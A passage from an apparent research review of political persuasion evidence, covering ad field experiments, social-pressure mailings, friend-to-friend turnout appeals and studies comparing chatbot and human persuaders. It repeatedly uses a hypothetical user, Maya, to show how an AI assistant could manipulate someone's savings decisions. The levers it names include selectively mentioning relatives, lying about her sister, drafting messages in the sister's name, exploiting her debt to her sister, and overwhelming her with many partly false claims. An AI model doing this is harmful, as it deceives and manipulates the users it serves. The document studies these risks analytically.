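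Critics object that many field experiments test too small a dose. One pollster likened them to giving people a single potato chip and then checking their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) answered the objection in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by randomizing who was shown an entire campaign's ads. Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. Ads appeared 754 times on the screen of the average person in the treatment group.

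Turnout changed by −0.06 percentage points overall, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. It rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) confirmed these estimates in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, and found larger effects with a machine-learning method. Neither team could observe whom people voted for.

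The newest large experiment, reported in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced political ads with other ads in the feeds of randomly chosen participants. Facebook users whose feeds Meta didn't change saw political ads an average of 132 times. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, political knowledge, polarization or opinions of the candidates. On Facebook, the researchers also tested removing only the ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data about users, and again found no reliable effect.

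This result is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it sounds. The researchers estimated that seeing the ads gained a party 0.020 net votes per person, with a confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.042. Someone who switches sides counts as two net votes, so the upper end would mean about two switchers per 100 people, more than the average presidential ad achieved in the 2020 surveys. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers wrote that the ads gained at most 30 net votes per $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of six for television, so the ads could have been a good investment. Campaigns had mostly aimed them at their own supporters, and only 26% of presidential impressions were attempts to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. The experiment measured the effect of the ads that campaigns bought, which may be much smaller than the largest effect social media ads can have.

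### Why effects shrink before election day

Four of the studies that Kalla and Broockman examined measured persuasion at more than one point in a general election campaign. The figures below are gains in percentage points, and only those in the first column are statistically significant.

| Race and medium | Early contact, surveyed soon after | Early contact, surveyed later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
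| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate seat, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Washington legislature, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

The second column shows decay. The television ads lost their effect within a week. Voters persuaded in the summer have months to drift back.

Late contact has weak results that decay cannot explain. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the final weeks voters have heard both sides' arguments in the news, so one more message adds little, and that most vote by party label. Campaigns do persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where there are no party labels, even when the race is competitive. In North Carolina, canvassers left leaflets about two other races at the same doors. Support rose by about 9 points for a candidate in a nonpartisan court race, but by a statistically insignificant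 3.5 points for the candidate for governor. This gap fits the explanation but could also be due to chance.

Inattention matters too, at least for ads. According to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, 91% to 96% of the people assigned to watch a campaign ad later said they had seen one, whereas a Facebook impression counts even if the user scrolls past the ad. But voters who had just talked to a canvasser on their doorstep were paying attention, and late canvassing still had no measurable effect on them.

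The evidence on timing is mixed. When Coppock and colleagues retested seven of their ads in different weeks, the ads worked about equally well early and late. In the Swayable archive, ads moved candidates' ratings less as the election approached, but their effect on vote choice showed no such decline. The late estimates in the table are also imprecise, each with a margin of roughly four points either way.

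These conditions protect voters better than they would protect Maya. She has no party label to guide her opinion of the investment fund, and no rival campaign is writing to her. She can also buy into the fund while she is still talking to the assistant, before any effect fades. The near-zero effects in general elections are therefore not an upper bound on how much an assistant could influence what she does with her savings.

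### Changing a vote and raising turnout

In 2016, Working America's canvassers raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 percentage points, but their attempts to change votes there had no detectable effect. A reminder to vote doesn't have to change anyone's opinion. However, a new voter adds only one vote to a side's margin, while a voter who switches from the other side adds two.

Researchers can check turnout in public records, but because the ballot is secret, they have to ask people how they voted or compare precinct totals. Acronym designed its campaign to change opinions, but the two-million-person experiment could measure only turnout, so its result doesn't show that digital ads fail to persuade.

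Digital ads have a poor record even at getting people to take part. Unan et al. (2024), in *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration*, ran three randomized trials in the UK and found no increase in registration among the groups the ads targeted. Some evidence suggests that ads can reduce turnout. PsyPost's *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* describes a study of the 2016 US election in which people exposed to such ads voted at a rate about 2% lower than people who weren't. The researchers made the two groups comparable in age, income, education and ideology, but the ads weren't randomly assigned. If advertisers targeted people who were already unlikely to vote for other reasons, the study would wrongly attribute their lower turnout to the ads. The 0.3-point fall among Trump leaners is smaller but better supported, because it was measured in a randomized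 experiment.

The same distinction applies to an assistant. If Maya had already decided to buy the fund but kept putting it off, a well-timed reminder could get her to buy it without changing her mind. An experiment that counts only purchases would record this as persuasion, so researchers need to ask people beforehand what they intend to do.

### What "four times as persuasive as an ad" compares

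In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an election. Talking for about six minutes with a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, this was roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

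That multiple implies an effect of about one point per ad, close to the survey results for those two years. Participants in those surveys had to watch the ads, so exposure was forced for both the ads and the conversation. But the comparison sets six minutes of argument against one short video, and it uses the shift among the other side's voters, whose views had the most room to change. David Rand, one of the researchers, described the effect to Scientific American as "on the order of a couple of percentage points" and "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from an ad. The multiple also depends on the benchmark, since 3.9 points is nearly five times the average for presidential ads in 2020 but only 1.7 times the average for ads in 2018.

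Comparing the chatbot with field results is much less fair. One voter in 800 is 0.125 percentage points, which would make the chatbot about 31 times as persuasive as a campaign. But the chatbot's participants had agreed to a conversation and answered questions as soon as it ended, whereas the campaign's voters could ignore its messages, also heard from the other side, and voted later. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the effects might not carry over to real political settings. Lin and colleagues still found roughly a third of the effect more than a month later.

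One experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) directly compared an AI conversation with a campaign video and found no advantage for the chatbot. Each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and both effects had fallen to about 5 points a month later. The experiment covered only one issue, but participants could not avoid either message, which removes the main source of unfairness in comparing the two.

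The same paper estimates that changing a vote outside a study would cost $100 with YouTube ads and $48 with a chatbot. It assumes that one ad view in 2,000 changes a vote, compared with one chatbot conversation in 20. Some difference is reasonable, because a person who holds a conversation has paid attention to it. But for the chatbot, the paper assumes the full effect from the survey, a month on. If only one conversation in 200 changed a vote, the cost would be $480.

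Nearly all of the chatbot's cost comes from finding people to talk to it. At $48 per vote and one vote per 20 conversations, each conversation costs $2.40, of which about $0.05 is for running the model. A company whose assistant people already use every day would pay only that $0.05, or about $1 per changed vote on the paper's assumption. Even if a conversation were no more effective than one view of an ad, the cost would be $100 per vote, the same as on YouTube.

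## Messages from friends, neighbors and trusted figures

The advertisers and canvassers in the general election experiments were strangers to the voters they approached. Political scientists have also tested appeals from friends and appeals in which a stranger mentions people the voter knows. Both resemble what an assistant could do with a user's messages more than an ordinary ad does. Most of these experiments measure turnout rather than opinions.

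### What changes when the recipient knows the sender

A trusted messenger is someone whose message carries weight because the recipient already knows or trusts them. Suppose a stranger writes to Maya, "This fund has low fees, and I think you should buy it," and a week later her sister sends her the same message. Maya will probably delete the stranger's message and read her sister's. She may also find her sister more credible, since her sister knows her finances and earns no commission. If her sister owns the fund, Maya also learns something about what people like her do with their savings.

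Other differences have little to do with the fund. Maya's sister has called her timid with money and may judge her again if she does nothing. Maya still owes her sister part of the $3,000 and may feel obliged to take her advice.

An assistant could supply some of this without the sister's help. It has Maya's attention, and it can tell her what her sister did or thinks. But it has never lent her money, and she won't have to face it at a family dinner. Having a friend deliver the message in an experiment changes attention, credibility, information about the group, fear of judgment and obligation all together, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect an assistant could reproduce. Green and McClellan (2020) draw a similar distinction for campaigns in *Turnout Nation*. Friends are easier to reach than strangers and presumably more credible, and a voter who promises a friend to vote will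 probably meet that friend again.

### Why friends who act alike may not influence each other

Friends, relatives and coworkers tend to be similar in whether they vote. *Yahtzee*, a paper on matching Facebook accounts to voting records, gives two possible reasons. Friends may influence each other, or people may choose friends who are already like them, a tendency called homophily. Friends also experience the same events, such as a local campaign that knocks on all their doors.

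Homophily alone can produce a pattern that looks like influence. Suppose half of all savers are keen on funds and 20% of them buy Maya's fund this month, while only 2% of the cautious half do. Suppose also that everyone's closest friend belongs to the same half as they do, and that nobody influences anybody. Then 18% of people whose closest friend bought the fund will buy it too, compared with 10% of those whose closest friend didn't. An analyst who saw only the purchases might conclude that a friend's purchase nearly doubles a person's chance of buying.

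Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan measured the size of this error in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (2009). They had daily data on 27.4 million users of an instant messaging network, some of whom adopted a new mobile app. They compared users whose friends had adopted the app with users who had no such friends but seemed equally likely to adopt it, judging by their demographics and past behavior. Homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion, and methods that ignored it overstated influence by 300% to 700%. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* treats their estimate as an upper bound on influence. Friends are also alike in ways the researchers had not recorded, and matching cannot remove the effects of those similarities from the estimate.

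Random assignment avoids the problem. If researchers choose at random whose friends receive a message, friends resemble each other equally in both groups, so any difference in behavior beyond what chance would produce must come from the message. A company that studied its assistant's logs without randomizing would badly overestimate the effect of mentioning a friend. Users who heard that a friend had bought the fund would buy it more often than others even if hearing it had no effect, because people with such friends were already more likely to buy it.

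### The fear of being seen not to vote

In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Gerber, Green and Larimer came close to separating the fear of judgment from the other influences. Before a 2006 Michigan primary, they sent one of four mailings to each of about 80,000 households and nothing to another 99,999. All four mailings urged people to do their civic duty and vote.

| What the mailing added | Turnout (%) | Gain over no mailing (points) |
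|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the reminder of civic duty | 31.5 | 1.8 |
| Notice that researchers would check public records but disclose nothing | 32.2 | 2.5 |
| The household's own voting records, and a plan to send an updated chart after the election | 34.5 | 4.9 |
| The same for the household and its neighbors | 37.8 | 8.1 |

These figures cover everyone assigned to a mailing, including people who threw it away unread. Of the largest gain, 5.6 of the 8.1 points appeared only when family or neighbors would find out who had voted. The sender was a stranger in every case, so a persuader doesn't need to be trusted to use relationships. They only need to know whose opinion the recipient might worry about and have a way to inform those people.

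The pressure worked about equally well on frequent and infrequent voters after Gerber and colleagues adjusted for their different starting turnout rates. It cost $1.93 per additional vote, compared with roughly $20 for canvassing.

Gerber and colleagues report that many recipients of the neighbors mailing called the number printed on it and demanded to be taken off the list. J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarizes randomized trials, adds that the effect later faded. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the mailing applied social conformity pressure, and the plan to publicize who failed to vote brought it close to coercion. Annoying people is less of a risk for a campaign that needs their vote once than for a company that wants them to keep using its assistant.

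### Friends' photographs on Facebook

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message at the top of their feeds. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places and had an "I Voted" button. It also displayed up to six photographs of friends who had pressed the button. Another 611,000 users saw the same message without photographs, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, matched 6.3 million of the users to voting records.

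Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users shown the message with photographs of their friends than among users shown the message alone. The message alone had an estimated effect of 0.00 points, with a margin of about half a point either way. Bond and colleagues counted everyone assigned to a group who opened Facebook that day, including people who had already voted or never noticed the message. Because only the photographs differed, this is one of the few direct measurements of the added effect of naming a person's friends.

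The photographs raised the share of users who pressed the button, which told their friends that they had voted, by 2.08 points. That is five times the gain in actual votes, so experiments that count only clicks can overstate how much a message changes behavior.

Bond and colleagues also tested whether the message affected friends of the people who saw it. They ranked friendships by how often two people interacted on Facebook and counted roughly the top fifth as close. For each close friend who was shown the message with photographs, a user became 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The average user had about ten close friends and 139 others, and the others had no detectable effect on turnout. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. The second estimate is less certain because the effect per friend is only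 just outside the range that chance would usually produce, −0.181 to 0.174, and the total multiplies that effect by ten friends and millions of users.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Facebook had begun sending some users a phone notification that brought people to the site, so comparing only those who logged in was no longer fair. The researchers instead counted everyone assigned to a group whom they could match to a voting record, about 15 million people, many of whom never opened Facebook that day. After adjusting for past voting, they found a turnout gain of 0.24 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the gain was 0.17 points and could have been due to chance. They estimated a gain of 0.35 points for people who logged in, close to the 2010 result.

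Under a narrower definition of closeness, each close friend assigned the banner added about 0.10 points, less than half the 2010 figure. The replication supports the finding that close friends pass the effect on, but suggests that the effect is smaller. It didn't retest the effect of the photographs, because nobody in 2012 received a version of the banner designed to leave out friends.

### Housemates and friends who get in touch

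Influence between close friends on Facebook may well have traveled through conversations that Facebook couldn't record. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) tested for influence more directly, in two experiments on households with two registered voters. Canvassers gave whoever answered the door either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, a pitch about recycling. Nickerson compared turnout among the housemates who had not come to the door. In both experiments, 60% of the increase in the propensity to vote passed to the housemate. If talking to the canvasser made one person 10 percentage points more likely to vote, the housemate became 6 points more likely.

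That figure describes only households where someone answered the door, and the effect across every household on a canvasser's list would be smaller. The influence also seems to stay within the household. *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels* (Dahlgaard et al.) cites a later experiment in which the effects of mailings spread within households, but the researchers detected no spread between them.

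Campaigns have tried to use these ties through relational organizing, in which supporters contact people they know. For *Social Pressure on Social Media*, Haenschen (2016) recruited seven local activists in Dallas County, Texas, who tagged their own Facebook friends in posts during early voting. Some posts only urged people to vote, some praised them for having voted before, and some shamed them for not having voted yet. Friends in each group believed their whole network could see the post, but only that group could.

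In a second kind of experiment, friends sent private texts. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (2021), by Schein, Vafa and colleagues, examines Outvote, an app that let users queue up contacts and text each a reminder to vote in the 2018 US midterm elections. The app randomly skipped 5% of the contacts in longer queues. Users often gave up before reaching the end, and some went back to text contacts the app had skipped. In the main sample, 43% of people assigned a text received one, as did 17% of those the app had skipped.

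The effect of assignment was therefore much smaller than the effect of a text. To estimate the effect of a text, the researchers divided the difference in turnout, 2.1 points, by the difference in the share texted, 0.25, which gives about 8.3 points. This estimate applies only to "compliers", the people who would get a text unless the app skipped them. In a follow-up paper, Schein, Blei and Green made the same kind of estimate for the 2020 presidential election, this time by shuffling the queues.

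Green and McClellan evaluated a more demanding program before local elections in 2019. Each of 43 volunteer "captains" listed about 20 friends, relatives or acquaintances. The researchers randomly chose half for the captain to contact, often several times and in live conversation. Captains asked their friends to promise to vote and to send a selfie afterwards.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Gain in turnout, points (95% interval) | Whom the figure covers |
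|---|---|---|---|
| Haenschen, public shaming | 117 | 24.3 (7 to 41) | Everyone assigned who hadn't voted before the tagging began |
| Schein and colleagues, texts in 2018 | 27,464 | 2.1 (0.3 to 3.9) | Everyone assigned |
| The same texts | 27,464 | 8.3 (1.2 to 15.3) | Compliers only |
| Schein and colleagues, texts in 2020 | 81,204 | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.7) | Compliers only |
| Green and McClellan, captains | 773 | 13.2 (6.9 to 19.5) | Everyone assigned |

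Haenschen's result is striking but imprecise, and her other experiments weaken the case for it. A year before the Dallas study, she tagged her own friends in Travis County and found that shaming raised *early* voting by 17 points. Over the whole voting period, her regression results imply a gain of only about 6 points, which could be due to chance. Some of the friends may have voted sooner than they would have otherwise. Haenschen argues that a second round of tagging obscured the overall result.

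In Dallas, friends who received only the plain reminder were no more likely to vote than the control group, and Haenschen concludes that a reminder from a friend is not enough without social pressure. But only 48 people got that reminder, too few to rule out a gain of 10 percentage points. The Outvote texts suggest that an ordinary reminder from a friend can work. Users sent the app's default wording, or something very close to it, 98% of the time, so the texts used little of what the sender knew about the recipient.

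A meta-analysis cited by Schein and colleagues found that mass texts from organizations raise turnout by an average of 0.44 percentage points. These texts reach more than 90% of their targets, so a fair comparison is about half a point for a text from an organization and 8.3 points for one from a friend. However, the two figures come from different studies of different people. To isolate the effect of the sender, researchers would also need a group that received the same words from a stranger, which the Outvote experiment did not have.

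The 2020 estimate is also much lower. Schein and colleagues point out that turnout reached a record that year, leaving fewer people to mobilize. The gap could also be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by precision, gives about 4 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), which is a better guide than the 2018 result alone.

### Doctors, celebrities and village gossips

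Advertisers on Facebook can show a user which friends already like a brand. In *Social Influence in Social Advertising* (2012), Bakshy, Eckles and colleagues compared ads with and without a small line of gray text naming such a friend. The line increased clicks and the number of people who connected with the advertiser, and the effect was largest when the user communicated with that friend often. These results cover all users shown the ads, whether or not they read the line. Since the researchers varied only the line, similarity between friends (homophily) can't explain the average effect. But they measured clicks and connections, not purchases, and the "I Voted" button showed that public gestures can be a poor guide to actions that take more effort.

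Other experiments used messengers whom the recipients knew of but had never met. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, Breza, Stanford and colleagues ran Facebook ads in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay home (*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections*, 2021). They randomly assigned counties to heavy or light advertising, and zip codes within counties to receive the ads or not. In the days before the holidays, travel fell by about 1 percentage point more in the heavily advertised counties than in the lightly advertised ones. The share of people who left home on the holiday itself didn't change. Recorded infections fell by 3.5% in the zip codes that got the ads.

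These figures cover everyone in an area, including the many residents who never watched a video, so they show that a small average effect can matter for public health. But we can't tell from them whether it mattered that the request came from health workers, because the researchers had no comparison group that heard the same request from other people.

In *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues separated the effect of a celebrity's name from the effect of the message. Forty-six Indonesian celebrities and organizations let the researchers post messages about vaccination from their Twitter accounts. Some messages came from the celebrity, while others were written by an ordinary user and shared by the celebrity. When a follower shared either kind, Twitter showed the next reader the original writer and the follower but hid anyone in between. These readers therefore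 saw similar messages from the same follower, some with a celebrity's name attached and some without. They were far more likely to like or share the ones with the name. Citing a source for the claim made people less likely to share it. The evidence that the campaign changed beliefs about vaccination was only suggestive.

In *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues asked Indian villagers who among them was best at spreading news. They then gave information either to the people named or to randomly chosen villagers. News of a raffle traveled further when it started with the nominated gossips, and in a separate trial more children were vaccinated when gossips spread word of the immunization clinics. The trials measured outcomes for whole villages, not specifically for the people who heard from a gossip. The gain probably came mainly from reach, because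 good gossips talk to a lot of people, though villagers may also have trusted them more.

The best evidence on political opinions comes from Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five progressive video creators from August to December 2024. The main results concern participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about the videos. Among them, those encouraged to follow progressive creators ended up about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal on policy than those encouraged to follow creators who avoided politics. By the conversion used earlier, that would put the average participant to the left of about 54% of the comparison group. Part of the gap came from the comparison group moving to the right. Following the progressive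 creators did not measurably change turnout.

Creators who seldom discussed politics shifted policy views about as much as those who discussed it constantly. Participants rated the less political creators as more trustworthy, and people who felt most connected to their creators changed their views most. This fits the idea that a bond formed over cooking or comedy makes later political advice more persuasive. But the researchers couldn't randomize trust, and people who grow attached to a creator may be easier to persuade for other reasons. The effect also required months of viewing with a cash incentive, though Chmel and colleagues argue that people who choose their own creators probably form a stronger bond.

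### Naming the friend or prompting the friend

The Facebook photographs and the gray line under the ads are the closest precedents for an assistant that truthfully tells Maya what her sister has done. They suggest a small effect on behavior. An assistant could have a larger effect by choosing whom to mention. Facebook picked photographs at random from the friends who had pressed the button, but Maya's assistant knows that her sister's opinion matters more to her than her manager's. It could also use private messages, whereas the friends on Facebook had chosen to make their votes or preferences visible.

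The Facebook message was also selective, showing friends who said they had voted and never friends who hadn't. An assistant that mentioned every relative who owned the fund, and none who had sold it, would be just as accurate about each person but could give Maya a false impression of what her family thinks.

None of the large experiments tested a false statement about a friend, which is a different kind of deception from posing as the friend. Haenschen came nearest in a third study, in which eight activists publicly praised or shamed one another for voting or not voting, regardless of what they had done. She found no consistent effect on the turnout of the friends who looked on. But these onlookers didn't know the people being praised or shamed, so the result is weak evidence about a lie concerning Maya's sister. If Maya believed the lie, she would have the same information and worry as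 if it were true, and it might work as well as the truth until she next spoke to her sister.

An assistant could also get the sister to deliver the message herself. Vote Rev, an organization that promotes relational organizing, has tested several ways for a stranger to prompt people to contact someone they know. In a 2018 experiment, it texted people who had voted early, asking them to mobilize their housemates. Its analysis found that the housemates' turnout rose by 1.1 percentage points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Vote Rev's *High traffic on-the-spot relational turnout* (2023) describes a larger trial before a Georgia runoff, in which canvassers asked passersby to text reminders to friends. Among 33,484 friends, turnout was 0.51 points higher for those assigned a text than for those assigned none. Vote Rev calls the method effective, but under a conventional two-sided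 test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 17% of the time if the texts had no effect. Both turnout figures cover everyone assigned, whether or not the message was sent. In the Georgia trial, some passersby only pretended to send the text or promised to do it later.

Asking people to contact their friends later worked less well. Before the 2022 midterms, a program described in Vote Rev's *High-traffic pledge collection* (2024) collected pledges from 30,838 people to remind their friends to vote. *High-traffic relational pledge collection* (2024) reports a preregistered trial in which messages reminding people of such pledges made a negligible difference to turnout among both the pledgers and their friends.

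Most relational campaigns thus achieve less than they could because people don't follow through. The captains achieved more than the app users or passersby, and in Ohio, where an organizer checked on them constantly, the gain was 17.1 points, compared with 9.5 elsewhere. That difference could be due to chance, but if the organizer did help, an assistant could do the same job at almost no cost. It could suggest that Maya's sister write to her, draft the message and, if the sister has chosen "Always allow", send it. The app's default wording worked in 2018, so the draft might not have to sound much like the sister. No one yet knows whether such messages stay as effective once people suspect that assistants write them.

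Most people already believe they should vote, which also gave these experiments an advantage that a persuader selling a fund would lack. Maya has no duty to buy the fund, and her sister's disapproval might just start an argument about money. But Maya does believe she should repay her sister, and an assistant could use that existing sense of obligation by presenting the fund as a way to repay her.

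## Chatbots that persuade with and without facts about the user

A chatbot in a persuasion experiment is a stranger to the participant, so it lacks the advantage that a friend's message has before the recipient reads it. It usually knows only what the participant types during the conversation, but it can still change people's minds. Personal facts are therefore useful to a persuader only if they improve on what the chatbot achieves without them.

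### Chatbots against human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten stances on UK policy, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The effects below are shifts in agreement relative to those of people who chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

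| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary workers from the survey platform Prolific | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned to practice against the AI that had beaten them. A coaching tool showed them how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, and their effect reached 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead in that experiment.

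The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Before that, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took 95 seconds. With the limits, the AI did about as well as the coached debaters, who were champions and had prepared for weeks (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

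The researchers surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One of the four experiments measured donations instead of attitudes. Together, the experiments covered 18,978 conversations, and the persuader and listener were strangers in all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, so Maya's sister might still be more persuasive than any of these models.

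*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a more common campaign tool, a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing for a policy. The video raised Americans' support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. On the same question, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* had found a video and an older model about equally persuasive. The newer comparison is still uneven, because the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, far more than fits into a minute of video.

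A second comparison, on the minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault left the video blank, so Chen and colleagues used the effect measured in the earlier study, reweighted to match their own participants. In November 2025 they tested newer models without a human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Companies have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate how persuasive current chatbots are. Lin and colleagues also had no human persuaders in their voter experiments. They compared their chatbots only with ads from other researchers' experiments.

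*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI and human persuaders almost equal. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favor, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But the search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, so they could not show any advantage an AI has in conversation. Nearly half of the participants came from the study in which the AI tied with a video. The results also varied much more between studies than chance would explain. The average therefore describes a mixture of old models and formats, and is weak evidence about a recent model in a long chat.

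### Why a flood of claims might persuade

The leading explanation for the AI's advantage is that it makes more factual claims. This explanation comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from psychology did worse than no strategy, including moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

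The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The debater experiments fit this pattern. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim. This smaller figure suggests that each additional claim adds less as the number of claims grows. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no reliable difference between AI and human persuaders.

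But slowing the AI down also lowered participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, both by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7 points. They may have lost interest while waiting a minute and a half for two sentences, although they stayed in these conversations as long as in the fast ones.

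Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the explanation. They used the same instruction to supply information and found no overall gain from it. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 moved opinion by only 11.0 points with the instruction and by 20.4 without it. When another model rated the conversations, heavy use of sources and numbers had no association with how far people's opinions moved. Suggestions of concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association. But the persuasion may have led to the suggestions, because a chatbot has more reason to suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded. The rating was also limited because it measured how prominent the evidence was rather than the number of claims.

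The experiment with the slowed AI is good evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write and how quickly. A reasonable guess is that the claims matter more than the amount of text, but none of these teams varied the number of claims while holding length and speed constant.

The accuracy of a chatbot's claims seems to matter little to how persuasive it is. In the 2025 experiments, instructing one version of GPT-4o to supply information made it more persuasive but lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims look like a by-product of making so many claims. In the debater experiments, participants were almost unable to tell when they had heard false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied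 or made things up.

Rational persuasion can be hard to distinguish from manipulation. Giving Maya 37 claims about the fund in 15 minutes, several of them wrong, may overwhelm her judgment even if the model uses no personal information about her.

### What GPT-4 gained from six facts

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that personal data makes a chatbot more persuasive. In the study, 900 people debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

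GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of higher agreement by 81% (interval 26% to 161%) compared with a human opponent who had no data. This figure combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the data, though people often quote it as the effect of personalization. The personalization premium is the difference in effect between GPT-4 with the facts and without them.

GPT-4 beat the human debaters when it had the facts and did not differ significantly from them without the facts. These results don't establish that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, because the difference between its two versions could still be due to chance. Hölbling and colleagues list only 300 participants for each of the study's two comparisons between GPT-4 and humans. If a direct comparison between the two versions were as precise as the 81% estimate, it could reliably establish an effect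 of the facts only if they raised the odds of agreement by more than about 44%. That is a rise from 50% to 59% for a participant who started with an even chance of agreeing. An effect of a few percentage points could easily go undetected in this experiment.

### What larger experiments found

Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, with 76,977 people, were large enough to measure a small increase in persuasion from giving a model personal information about the user. The researchers tried three ways of providing this information and randomly varied whether the model received any.

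| Method | Facts about the participant | How the system used them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Their rating of the issue from 0 to 100, and their written explanation of it | The researchers added both to the model's instructions |
| Fine-tuning (additional training on examples) | The same, plus age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view and how important they found the issue | The model trained on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with these facts |
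| Reward modeling | The same eleven items | A second model used them to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade this person most |

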